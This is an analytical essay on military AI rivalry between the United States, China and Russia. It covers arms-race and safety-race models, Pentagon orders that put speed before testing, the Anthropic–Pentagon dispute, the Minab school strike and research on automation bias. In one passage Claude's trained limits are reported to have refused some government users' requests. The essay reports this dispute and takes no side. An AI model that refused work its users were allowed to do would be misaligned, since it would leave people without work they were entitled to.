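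The clearest American reaction is Replicator, a programme that the Pentagon announced in August 2023. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reports that it was supposed to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China. Breaking Defense describes the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group as Replicator's replacement. The largest American request for autonomous weapons therefore grew out of a programme that officials openly justified by pointing to China.

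The Beijing parade of September 2025 is a more doubtful case. *China's AI Arsenal* reports that Washington saw it as confirmation that China wanted to erode American advantages. Pentagon officials reportedly judged that their own uncrewed combat aircraft were behind China's.

The United States was already developing aircraft like those in China's Victory Day parade. SOFREP's *China’s Victory Day Parade Was a Live-Fire Syllabus for Future War*, a commentary on a military news site, compared the parade with American programmes under way at the time, including Replicator, the Air Force's drones for accompanying fighters, and a Navy laser that had shot down a target drone. The parade can't have started these programmes, though it may have sped them up.

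When the 2027 request came out seven months after the parade, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, Jules Hurst, gave a different reason for the drone money, saying that drone warfare was "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield".

These cases show that each country watches the other closely and sometimes buys weapons in response. Estimating *a* would also require knowing how much less either would have bought without a rival, which these cases don't show.

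### Wars, companies, officials and falling costs

Current wars are probably the most important alternative explanation. They explain nearly all of what Russia has done with recognition software and much of Maven's early history. They also affect countries that aren't fighting. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge it likely that wars outside the great powers' direct rivalry speed up competition in military AI, because these wars demonstrate what works and spread it. Their judgement doesn't cover the size of the effect.

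It is hard to tell whether countries are responding to recent wars or to their rivals. An American general who saw cheap drones destroy tanks in Ukraine might want more drones for any future war, or might fear that China has drawn the same lesson, and would probably ask for the same budget either way.

Companies also have an interest in military AI. *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026), in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, notes that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military uses of their AI at the start of 2024 and reversed their positions within a year. It attributes the change to the prospect of Pentagon money. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to seek military partnerships and lighter regulation.

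Manson puts more weight on political pressure. In her account, tension with China did a lot to change technology executives' minds, and the military and Congress deliberately told them that working with the Pentagon was patriotic. Both explanations could be true, since executives can be motivated by both patriotism and the contracts.

Company interests explain the recent growth of military AI better than its beginnings. Google left Maven in 2018 despite the money, and a senior Palantir official told Manson that Palantir had not been interested in AI until Cukor pressed it. Palantir has since gained a great deal from Maven and now has a strong reason to want the programme to grow.

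Officials can also use talk of a race to win budgets. Hegseth has said that military AI "is going to be a race", according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Horowitz doubted the comparison with the space race but saw some use in such language, because it can push a slow government to act. Claims of a race are difficult to disprove because outsiders can't easily check how good a rival's software is.

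Ambition inside a bureaucracy can also hold projects back. Horowitz observed that the Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate, had been hesitant about uncrewed aircraft. The Navy's prototype drone, the X-47B, could take off from a carrier and land on it by itself, but the Navy passed over an armed successor and bought a refuelling drone to support its crewed fighters. Maven met less of this resistance because software that screens video doesn't threaten anybody's high-status job. Steckler also found that bureaucracy was one of eight bottlenecks for autonomous drones. Officials' interests probably have more influence on which projects grow than on a country's total spending.

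Falling costs affect every country at once, so they can produce what looks like an arms race. With free detectors and cheap onboard computers, two countries might each equip thousands of drones in the same year without reacting to each other. But lower prices alone don't explain bigger budgets. If the price halves and a military buys twice as many drones, it spends the same as before. For the Pentagon to ask for $54 billion, it must also want far more drones than it used to.

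In Richardson's model, cheaper arms correspond to a smaller *m*. When *m* falls from 1 to 0.6, two countries that react moderately to each other settle at 100 units instead of 20, and at 0.4 they never settle. So falling costs can make a stable rivalry escalate without limit, even if neither country becomes more hostile or afraid.

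## Does competition make militaries deploy sooner and test less?

Competition can lead a military to field software sooner and test it less, but mainly when poorly tested software still gives it an advantage. American officials have ordered faster fielding and cut the staff who check weapons, and often mention adversaries when they explain why. It is harder to show that they would have acted differently without a rival.

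The usual argument is that a military that fields a new detector before its enemy does can find more targets for a while. Testing takes months, so a military that tests thoroughly loses some of that lead. Neither side can trust the other to wait, the argument goes, so both field early and end up with worse systems than if they had waited.

### When does fielding early pay?

Suppose two countries have each built a missile-launcher detector and must choose between testing it for a year and fielding it now. The numbers below show how well each country does, and higher is better. If untested detectors usually work, the results might be:

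| | Rival tests | Rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| Country tests | 3 each | Country 1, rival 4 |
| Country fields early | Country 4, rival 1 | 2 each |

If the rival tests, the country gets 4 by fielding early and 3 by testing. If the rival fields early, the country gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by testing. Fielding early is better either way. The rival faces the same choice, so both field early and get 2, when they could both have tested and got 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

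Now suppose untested detectors often fail. If only one country fields early, it gets only 2, because it wastes missiles on decoys and lorries, and the country that tests gets 1.5. If both field early, each gets 1. A country now does better by testing, whether its rival tests (3 rather than 2) or fields early (1.5 rather than 1).

In between is a case where the best choice depends on the rival:

| Untested detectors | If the rival tests | If the rival fields early | Best choice |
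|---|---|---|---|
| Usually work | Test 3, field early 4 | Test 1, field early 2 | Field early |
| Fail fairly often | Test 3, field early 2.8 | Test 1.3, field early 1.4 | Do what the rival does |
| Fail very often | Test 3, field early 2 | Test 1.5, field early 1 | Test |

Trust can change the outcome only in the middle row. If untested detectors usually work, a country would field them early whether or not it expected its rival to test, and if they fail very often, it would test first either way.

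The answer therefore depends on whether an unreliable system still helps, which varies with the task. If nearly every vessel in an area is hostile, even a weak detector is usually right when it flags one. On land, where launchers are rare, more than half of what a much better detector flags can be false alarms. The same country could therefore have good reason to rush its naval software into use but test its army's software thoroughly first.

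Leaders might also rush a system that fails very often if they care more about being ahead than about their own payoff. A country that fields such a system alone gets 2 points and its rival gets 1.5. The country does worse than if both had tested, but it is half a point ahead. If leaders care only about that gap, fielding early is again the better choice whatever the rival does. Treating military AI as a race can therefore lead to a reckless decision that the original payoffs would not.

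The game includes only the consequences for the two militaries. If a missile hits a bus instead of a launcher, the attacker may lose little more than the missile, so a military may test less thoroughly for faults that endanger other people than for those that endanger its own troops. The game also treats testing as a single decision, although developers update detectors repeatedly. Fielding a poor version early can show them what to fix.

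### The safety-race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a related problem in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

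A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's victory. Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by *d*. Let *s* be the leader's safety level, the probability that its win would be safe. The second team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking gives the second team a higher payoff whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader has to keep its safety at or below that level to stay ahead.

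With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 40%, while shrinking the lead to 0.05 at full enmity raises it to 95%. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Horowitz worried about nearly the opposite in military AI, that countries assume the worst about progress they can't see. Teams in the model don't exaggerate their rivals' capabilities when they lack information.

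Much of the model doesn't fit target recognition, because it has one winner, one deployment and a disaster that ruins everybody. A faulty launcher detector kills people near the supposed launcher, and its developers can retrain it the next month. But the idea that a country with a clear lead has more time to test than one in a close contest probably does apply. If so, the United States should have the most time to test recognition software used at headquarters, where it seems to have a clear lead.

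### What the January 2026 strategy orders

In the AI strategy he issued to the Department of War in January 2026, Hegseth claimed such a lead but wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins". He said officials must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue what people intend. Hegseth didn't define the term, so it's unclear whether his comparison covers ordinary errors such as mistaking a bus for a launcher.

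Several orders put this ranking into practice. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove "blockers" to rapid fielding, and told them to weigh risks as if the country were at war. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. The newest commercial models should reach troops within 30 days of public release, and a supplier's ability to meet that schedule is now a main criterion for buying from it.

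The 30-day order mostly affects language models, because military detectors, such as those that identify Chinese destroyers, are not released to the public. It still affects targeting, because language models now sort and summarize what the detectors find. Testers can run thousands of automated tests in a month, but they don't have time for a long exercise that would show how a model affects its users' judgement.

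Hegseth also told officials to measure how fast the seven main projects deploy software, how much troops use it, and its "mission impact." None of the required measures is an error rate. Officials could count strikes on the wrong targets as part of mission impact, but they could also satisfy the order by counting only hits on intended targets.

The strategy still calls for testing, through constant experiments in the field with feedback from users within days, much as the 18th Airborne Corps improved the Maven Smart System. This works well for faults that users can see, such as a false alert on a screen, but badly for launchers that the software misses, because users never learn that they were there. To measure those misses, testers need a place where they already know the position of every launcher, and setting that up takes time.

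In June 2026 President Trump also directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Weaver (2026) in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*.

### Cuts to the offices that check

The Pentagon began cutting its testing staff before the strategy came out. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to find out whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its government staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support, which the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. By law, a major weapons programme still can't enter full production until the office has reported on its tests. With half the people, the office will have to examine fewer programmes or examine each less closely.

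In March 2025 news organizations reported that the Pentagon planned to close its policy office for reducing civilian harm and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which advises and trains commanders. Congress had written the centre into law, so officials can't abolish it on their own, but they can leave it with very few staff. It is unclear how many people still do this work. Their work matters to pattern recognition partly because they help investigate strikes that went wrong. If nobody establishes what a missile hit, developers can't find out how often their detector was mistaken in combat.

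Outsiders know more about the staff behind what the Pentagon calls Responsible AI, its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The Government Accountability Office examined this approach in *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon's AI office had filled only three of ten authorized Responsible AI posts by February. The council meant to coordinate this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an article on a small news site, adds that officials from four parts of the department ran into problems in those months that the council could have helped with.

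GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Four respondents said that no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI principles, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten is a small sample of the 378 AI uses the department had reported. A system can also pass ordinary engineering tests without any requirement that matches those principles, so the survey is better evidence of patchy oversight than of unsafe software.

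A change in whom the AI office reports to may matter as much as the vacancies. Until August 2025 the office, which oversees Responsible AI, reported to the deputy secretary of defense. It now reports to the undersecretary for research and engineering, who also runs the board that waives requirements and receives the monthly figures on speed. The undersecretary therefore has to speed up projects while supervising the people who might want to delay them.

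GAO recommended that the AI office define how the council works and fill its staffing gaps. The department agreed to both recommendations.

### Where Directive 3000.09 stands

The most important rule on autonomous weapons is still the Pentagon's 2023 Directive 3000.09, which defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires developers to test such weapons under realistic conditions and to design them so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons twice, before development and before fielding. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

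The president's deadline for updating the directive passed in September, and no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is presumably still in force. Just Security argued in July that the directive's definitions need an update but not an overhaul. Even a small change to them could have large effects, because most weapons that count as semi-autonomous don't need senior review. If the Pentagon interpreted "specific target groups" more broadly, some weapons would no longer need that review, even though the requirement itself would remain in place.

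The directive is also Pentagon policy, not a statute, so on a plain reading the Barrier Removal Board could waive the directive's testing requirements. Hegseth's strategy doesn't mention the directive, however, and nothing public suggests that the board has tried to waive them. Congress has kept some oversight by requiring the Pentagon to notify it within 30 days of any change to the directive.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

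Suppliers can also limit how a military uses AI, and in 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove such limits. The strategy gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" wording to every contract for AI services. Anthropic, whose language model Claude the Pentagon had been using since March 2025, refused the wording.

According to Anthropic's court filing, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarizes, the Pentagon first insisted on "all lawful uses" in September 2025. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude isn't safe for the first and that the law on the second is out of date. According to Constantin's *Anthropic* (2026), emails released by a court also show that the two sides were fighting over these safeguards, not access to Claude.

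On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused on the 26th, and the next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

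The Pentagon's case rests on whether it can depend on Claude in a war. A commander does need to know beforehand what a tool used in combat will refuse to do. Anthropic trains limits into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation already under way. These facts persuaded two of the three judges in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

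Anthropic replies that once Claude is running on classified systems, the company can't access it, change it or shut it down. By Anthropic's account, the Pentagon then began to worry instead that the company could change each new version before delivery. The 30-day schedule makes that worry more serious, because frequent new versions give a supplier more chances to change something. They also give the Pentagon more versions to test.

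Two courts have reached different results on two parallel designations:

| Date (2026) | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August | Federal district court in San Francisco | Blocked the designation before it as unlawful retaliation |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit appeals court | Upheld the exclusion of Claude under a 2018 supply-chain law, 2–1 |
| 13 October | D.C. Circuit appeals court | Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court |

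In the first case, Judge Rita Lin found no meaningful threat to national security, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Under her ruling, the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but it could not punish Anthropic more widely, for example by telling military contractors to end unrelated business with the company, according to Popular AI (2026) in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. In the second case, the majority held that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its public support of AI regulation.

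The appeals court had apparently not ruled on Anthropic's request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. Most accounts of the negotiations come from one side or the other, and CDR Salamander (2026) complained in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* that first-hand reports of the details are rare.

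Neither ruling settles whether Claude is reliable enough to help choose targets without a person. The deployment game depends on the same question, and the two sides disagree about who should answer it. A supplier knows its model best, but it isn't accountable for the outcome of a war. The military is accountable and can test the model on secret data, but it has just cut the staff who would run many of those tests.

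The dispute also shows competition between American companies rather than between countries. If one company refuses a use, the Pentagon can turn to another that will accept it, so companies have a commercial reason to drop their limits. Some of their staff seem to dislike this. Employees of OpenAI and Google, both competitors of Anthropic, filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic.

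### Why militaries might test anyway

Soldiers often refuse to use tools that don't work. The special operators in Somalia disconnected Maven's first software even though the Pentagon was in a hurry to field it, and the Indo-Pacific Command avoided Maven's AI for years. A military gains nothing by fielding software early if its troops switch it off. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for Responsible AI likewise argued that safeguards would speed up adoption, because troops would trust a system sooner if it had been checked.

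Hegseth's strategy could make it harder for units to refuse AI software. Officials are to decide which AI projects to keep mainly by how much people use them and how they affect missions. This should help weed out useless software, but it also gives project managers a reason to push their software on reluctant units.

The law also limits haste. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive statutes, so the test office must still report on major programmes and the military must still follow the laws of war. These duties constrain large weapons programmes more than they constrain a detector that developers update every few weeks. Britain has no good solution to this problem either, since its rules require new evidence of safety as the software changes.

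The best argument for speed is that people also die because of delay. Suppose drones are killing ten soldiers a month, and a new drone detector would save five of them without further testing. During a six-month test, 30 soldiers would die whom the detector would have saved. If there is a 20% chance that the detector has a serious fault which the test would find, the test saves lives on average only if the fault would kill more than 150 people. The threshold for a one-month test is 25. A short test is therefore much easier to justify than a long one, and a detector whose faults could bring down an airliner deserves more testing than one that guards empty desert.

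American officials make roughly this case for weapons against drones. A spokesperson said the task force responsible won't tolerate "slow-moving bureaucracy" when the threat moves fast, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. A later memo is meant to reform the long approval process for buying and fielding such weapons, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The argument is good for defending a base that drones are already attacking, but much weaker for a detector meant for a war that hasn't started, because taking time to test that detector now would lead to deaths only if the war began before the tests were finished.

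### Testing in China and Russia

The PLA has its own reasons for caution. It is the armed wing of the Communist Party, whose leaders place great weight on controlling it, and unpredictable weapons are harder to control. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed 59 Chinese journal articles by defence experts and found many doubts about whether military AI can be trusted and whether China can test it properly. The PLA's purchases of testing tools suggest that it shares some of these doubts.

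None of this shows how much testing a Chinese detector gets before it reaches a unit. China publishes no equivalent of GAO's audits, and experts who raise concerns in journals may have little influence on what officers buy. The PLA's short deadlines could mean that it is fielding systems hastily, or only that it is ordering prototypes.

Russia tests in combat and has even tried out new drones, modified Molniyas, on the city of Zaporizhzhia. The deployment game has a different outcome for Russia because a failed drone costs it a few hundred dollars and most of the people at risk are Ukrainians. It is unknown whether Russia runs strict tests at home before it sends such drones to the front.

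The United States looks like the most careless of the three largely because it publishes its orders and audits itself, whereas a Chinese memo that put speed first would probably stay secret.

### Did rivalry cause the changes?

Officials have given various reasons for the American changes, and only some of those reasons involve a rival:

| Change | Official reason | Other likely influence |
|---|---|---|
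| Speed orders, January 2026 | A race with adversaries | Rapid progress in commercial AI, dislike of regulation |
| Cuts to the test office, May 2025 | Duplicated work and cost | Anger at the office's scrutiny |
| No meetings of the Responsible AI council, late 2024 to August 2025 | Other priorities | Staff shortages |
| Faster approval of weapons against drones, autumn 2026 | A fast-moving threat | Recent wars |
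| Exclusion of Claude, March 2026 | Doubt about whether it would work when needed | Retaliation, according to Judge Lin |

The strategy is the best evidence that rivalry causes haste, but Hegseth named no rival country in its unclassified text. He wrote that accelerating commercial AI innovation in America was fuelling the race. He also wanted office software fielded as fast as weapons. Fear of China would explain rushing out ship detectors much better than rushing out paperwork tools, so a general preference for speed probably explains a good part of the strategy.

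Rivalry explains the other changes less well. Hegseth justified the cuts to the test office mostly on grounds of efficiency. CNN reported that the cuts followed the office's decision to oversee tests of Golden Dome, Trump's missile-defence project, which suggests a dispute within Washington. The Responsible AI council stopped meeting before Hegseth took office and more than a year before the strategy.

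There is therefore good support for the claim that competition can reduce testing, including from the war in Ukraine, where both sides field new drones within months. For the United States, there is strong evidence that officials want fewer checks and use rivalry to justify this, but only moderate evidence that rivalry made them want fewer checks.

Even a convenient justification can affect what other countries do. Chinese planners can read Hegseth's strategy, but they can't know how many tests American developers still run. If they believe that untested detectors fail fairly often but not always, their best choice is to do whatever they expect the United States to do, which Hegseth has described in writing.

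## What happens to human checking when targets come fast?

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Officials say people make the final decision on every strike. They have not said how long those people spent on each target, how often they rejected one, or how many targets came from recognition software.

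The worst known mistake of that day destroyed a girls' school in the city of Minab. The public evidence points to old intelligence that people failed to check before the war, and it doesn't show that software picked out the school. The demand for targets seems to have contributed, because officers in a hurry reportedly skipped checks they would normally make.

### What Maven did in the war on Iran

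A spokesperson for US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Manson that the command used AI tools to generate "points of interest". US forces had used the same phrase for the targets they sent to Ukraine. Manson said in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* that the phrase implies AI helps to develop targets but does not decide to attack them.

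The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US Air Force officer, reports that the Maven Smart System drew on hundreds of intelligence sources during the war and that Claude helped to reason about the targets. The officer also describes the use of AI to warn aircrews of Iranian threats, which puts no civilians at risk. A false warning might send an aircraft on a detour, which is less serious than the deaths a false target can cause. An Air Force commander said AI had cut the time needed to get these warnings to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

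Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, said in March that people would always decide "what to shoot and what not to shoot and when to shoot" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). He added that AI could reduce some processes from hours or days to seconds. Human approval can also be very quick. Kraus reports that one officer who had used Maven before the war described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

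*Lavender*, Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, draws on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about software of the same name, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the officers believed the software was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military disputes this account and says analysts have to examine each target independently. The software worked on records about people, not pictures of vehicles, but the reviewer's job was much the same. No comparable account of review times in the Iran war is public.

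### How much time does each target get?

One team reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each, and ten teams sharing the work would have about 14 minutes. The number of teams CENTCOM had is not public. The table compares the first day with the average over the war's first 38 days (about 340 targets a day) and with a hypothetical month of preparation.

| Targets to review | One team | Ten teams |
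|---|---|---|
| 1,000 during the first 24 hours | 86 seconds each | 14 minutes each |
| 340 a day, the 38-day average | 4 minutes each | 42 minutes each |
| 1,000 during the 30 days before a war | 43 minutes each | 7 hours each |

These figures are based on the assumption that every target needs a separate review. If CENTCOM counted each building in a military compound as a target, one team could check a dozen of them together. Some reviews need several people, such as a lawyer and an image analyst, which makes it harder to add teams.

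When reviewers have less time per target, mistakes can grow faster than the number of strikes. If a force considers *N* targets, a share *e* of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share *c* of the wrong ones, it carries out *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) mistaken strikes. Suppose a force considers 100 targets a day, 2% are wrong, and careful reviewers catch 90% of those. It makes one mistaken strike every five days. If the pace rises to 1,000 a day and hurried reviewers catch only half, it makes ten a day. Mistakes rise fiftyfold while targets rise tenfold, even though the software is no less accurate. These error rates are invented, but CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold increase in pace.

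Advance preparation can leave much less to check on the day of a strike, because most buildings stay where they are. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, relaying The Washington Post, reports that American officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years and added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. Analysts could therefore have studied a headquarters for days, so that on the morning of the war an officer only had to confirm that nothing had changed. For such a target, 86 seconds might be enough. A guest commentary from RUSI argues that where human judgement "sits in time" is becoming the central question of command.

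Preparing a target list in advance doesn't help much with a mobile launcher that appears an hour before the strike. The list also goes out of date, since a building that was a barracks five years ago may now be a clinic. A long list saves time on the first day only if somebody keeps checking it, and each added target means more checking.

### The school in Minab

The main facts of the Minab strike are fairly well established. Amnesty International found that guided weapons directly hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and 12 other structures in the neighbouring compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Just Security, missile fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to have used in the war. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but a preliminary US military inquiry concluded that American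 forces had carried out the attack, according to two US officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

Amnesty puts the number of dead at 156, including more than 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults.

The reason for the mistake is less certain. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a person familiar with the preliminary findings who said that CENTCOM took the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The record of what analysts could have known goes back more than a decade:

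| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the base and the school on a single site |
| 2016 | Images show a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school |
| 2019 | An American analyst notes that the building has changed |
| December 2025 | Images show many people playing in the schoolyard |
| 28 February 2026 | The missile hits the school |

According to the Los Angeles Times, as relayed by The Decoder, the analyst recorded the change in a software tool not linked to the official target database, and the warning never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, asked in a letter to Hegseth why the Pentagon had ignored the analyst's concerns. If the newspaper is right, the people who approved the target may never have seen those concerns.

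According to CNN's sources, there was another warning in the target databases, which showed that the information on many Iranian sites was out of date and needed checking before use. Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway for the sake of "expediency", as The New Arab recounts in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

*知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, summarizes CNN's report more fully. As war approached, Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers to supply targets quickly. Analysts had too little time to update everything, so they began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats. When the war started, many lower-priority sites still had old information, some of it from ten years earlier.

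It made sense to start with the launchers, since they could kill American troops within hours. But commanders didn't have to strike the unchecked sites that day. A naval base that poses little immediate threat will usually still be there a week later, so leaving it off the first day's list would probably have done little harm. CNN's account relies on three anonymous sources, and the Pentagon hasn't confirmed it.

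Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that US forces had improved their procedures in recent years. They used several sources of intelligence, had teams to advise on civilians in the area, and confirmed that a target was lawful before approving a strike. No public evidence links the Minab strike to the Pentagon's reported cuts in its civilian-protection offices.

### Was AI to blame?

Former military officials and others familiar with the operation told Semafor that people, not an algorithm, made the mistakes. According to Newser's summary of the Semafor report, they said analysts had missed small but important changes in satellite images. The analysts had also either overlooked the school or never entered it in the databases, although a brightly painted wall separated it from the rest of the compound. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also described a probable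 intelligence error on the target list.

The military inquiry was reportedly considering human error, a fault in AI-assisted targeting software, or both. Officials told reporters that an AI fault was unlikely, according to Just Security. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), published in Newsweek, summarises other press reports in which US officials mentioned over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. An officer could have relied too much on the software even if it misidentified nothing, for example by assuming that any target displayed in Maven had already been checked.

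Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Both companies have an interest in giving these answers. But Anthropic has said it can't access Claude on classified systems, so Amodei may well not know.

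The known failures were mostly in older technology. One of the databases dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. If CNN's sources are right, both databases flagged old information and commanders overrode the warnings. That is close to the opposite of automation bias, because the commanders trusted the warnings too little.

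AI could still have contributed indirectly. If commanders know that Maven can process 1,000 targets a day, they may ask for 1,000, and the analysts who keep the records up to date can't work ten times faster. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. He also worried that reviewers had very little time. This is a plausible explanation for the pressure on analysts, but no evidence yet shows that Maven caused it. Even without AI, leaders planning a surprise attack would probably have wanted a long target list.

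The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this, but O'Connor reports that it had not published them by 26 November. CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that an officer from outside CENTCOM submitted an initial report in April, and that CENTCOM has held it since. One official told Cohen that the delay was needed to examine failures going back years. In July lawmakers demanded the report's release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Trump said that month that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report.

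### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) tested automation bias in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After their first answer, some saw a suggestion supposedly from a human analyst or an AI system and could then change their answer. The researchers varied how they described the adviser, including how thoroughly it had been tested, and compared the results with those of people who saw no suggestion.

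Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and the description of the AI also affected people's choices.

If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short course on AI could make them worse at checking it than no course would. Maven's user base has grown so quickly that many of its users must be fairly new to it. But the participants were ordinary adults whose mistakes hurt nobody, and AI has become much more familiar since the experiment, so the exact shape of the curve may no longer hold.

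Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) simulated decisions to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its mark and decided whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. After they decided, a robot gave its opinion. It disagreed at random, but participants reversed their decisions in most of those cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

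The task was deliberately hard, and people who aren't sure what they saw have some reason to listen to a second opinion. But they had no way to tell that this one was worthless. An analyst who has another sensor feed and enough time to check it is in a better position.

Training alone does not remove the problem. In a 1998 simulator study, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave professional airline pilots misleading automated cues, and the pilots made mistakes they could have avoided by checking other instruments. Telling pilots they would be held accountable made no significant difference, but those who already felt responsible for their own performance checked more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots later remembered seeing confirming evidence that had never appeared, which suggests that investigators should examine computer logs as well as interview the people involved.

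More recently, the US Air Force tested AI with trained battle managers in its 2025 DASH experiments. It reported that software could propose courses of action up to 90% faster than people, and that 97% of the best software's proposals were workable, compared with 48% of the people's. This is good evidence that the software can help with planning under test conditions. But the results don't show how often people notice a bad proposal, so they aren't a test of automation bias. At 97%, a user would see about 32 workable proposals for every unworkable one, which would make it easy to stop checking them.

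A better test for Maven would give trained analysts a mix of correct and deliberately wrong detections, allowing 90 seconds for some and 15 minutes for others. Testers could then count how many errors the analysts caught and how many real targets they wrongly rejected. No published trial of Maven appears to have done this, although the Pentagon may have secret results.

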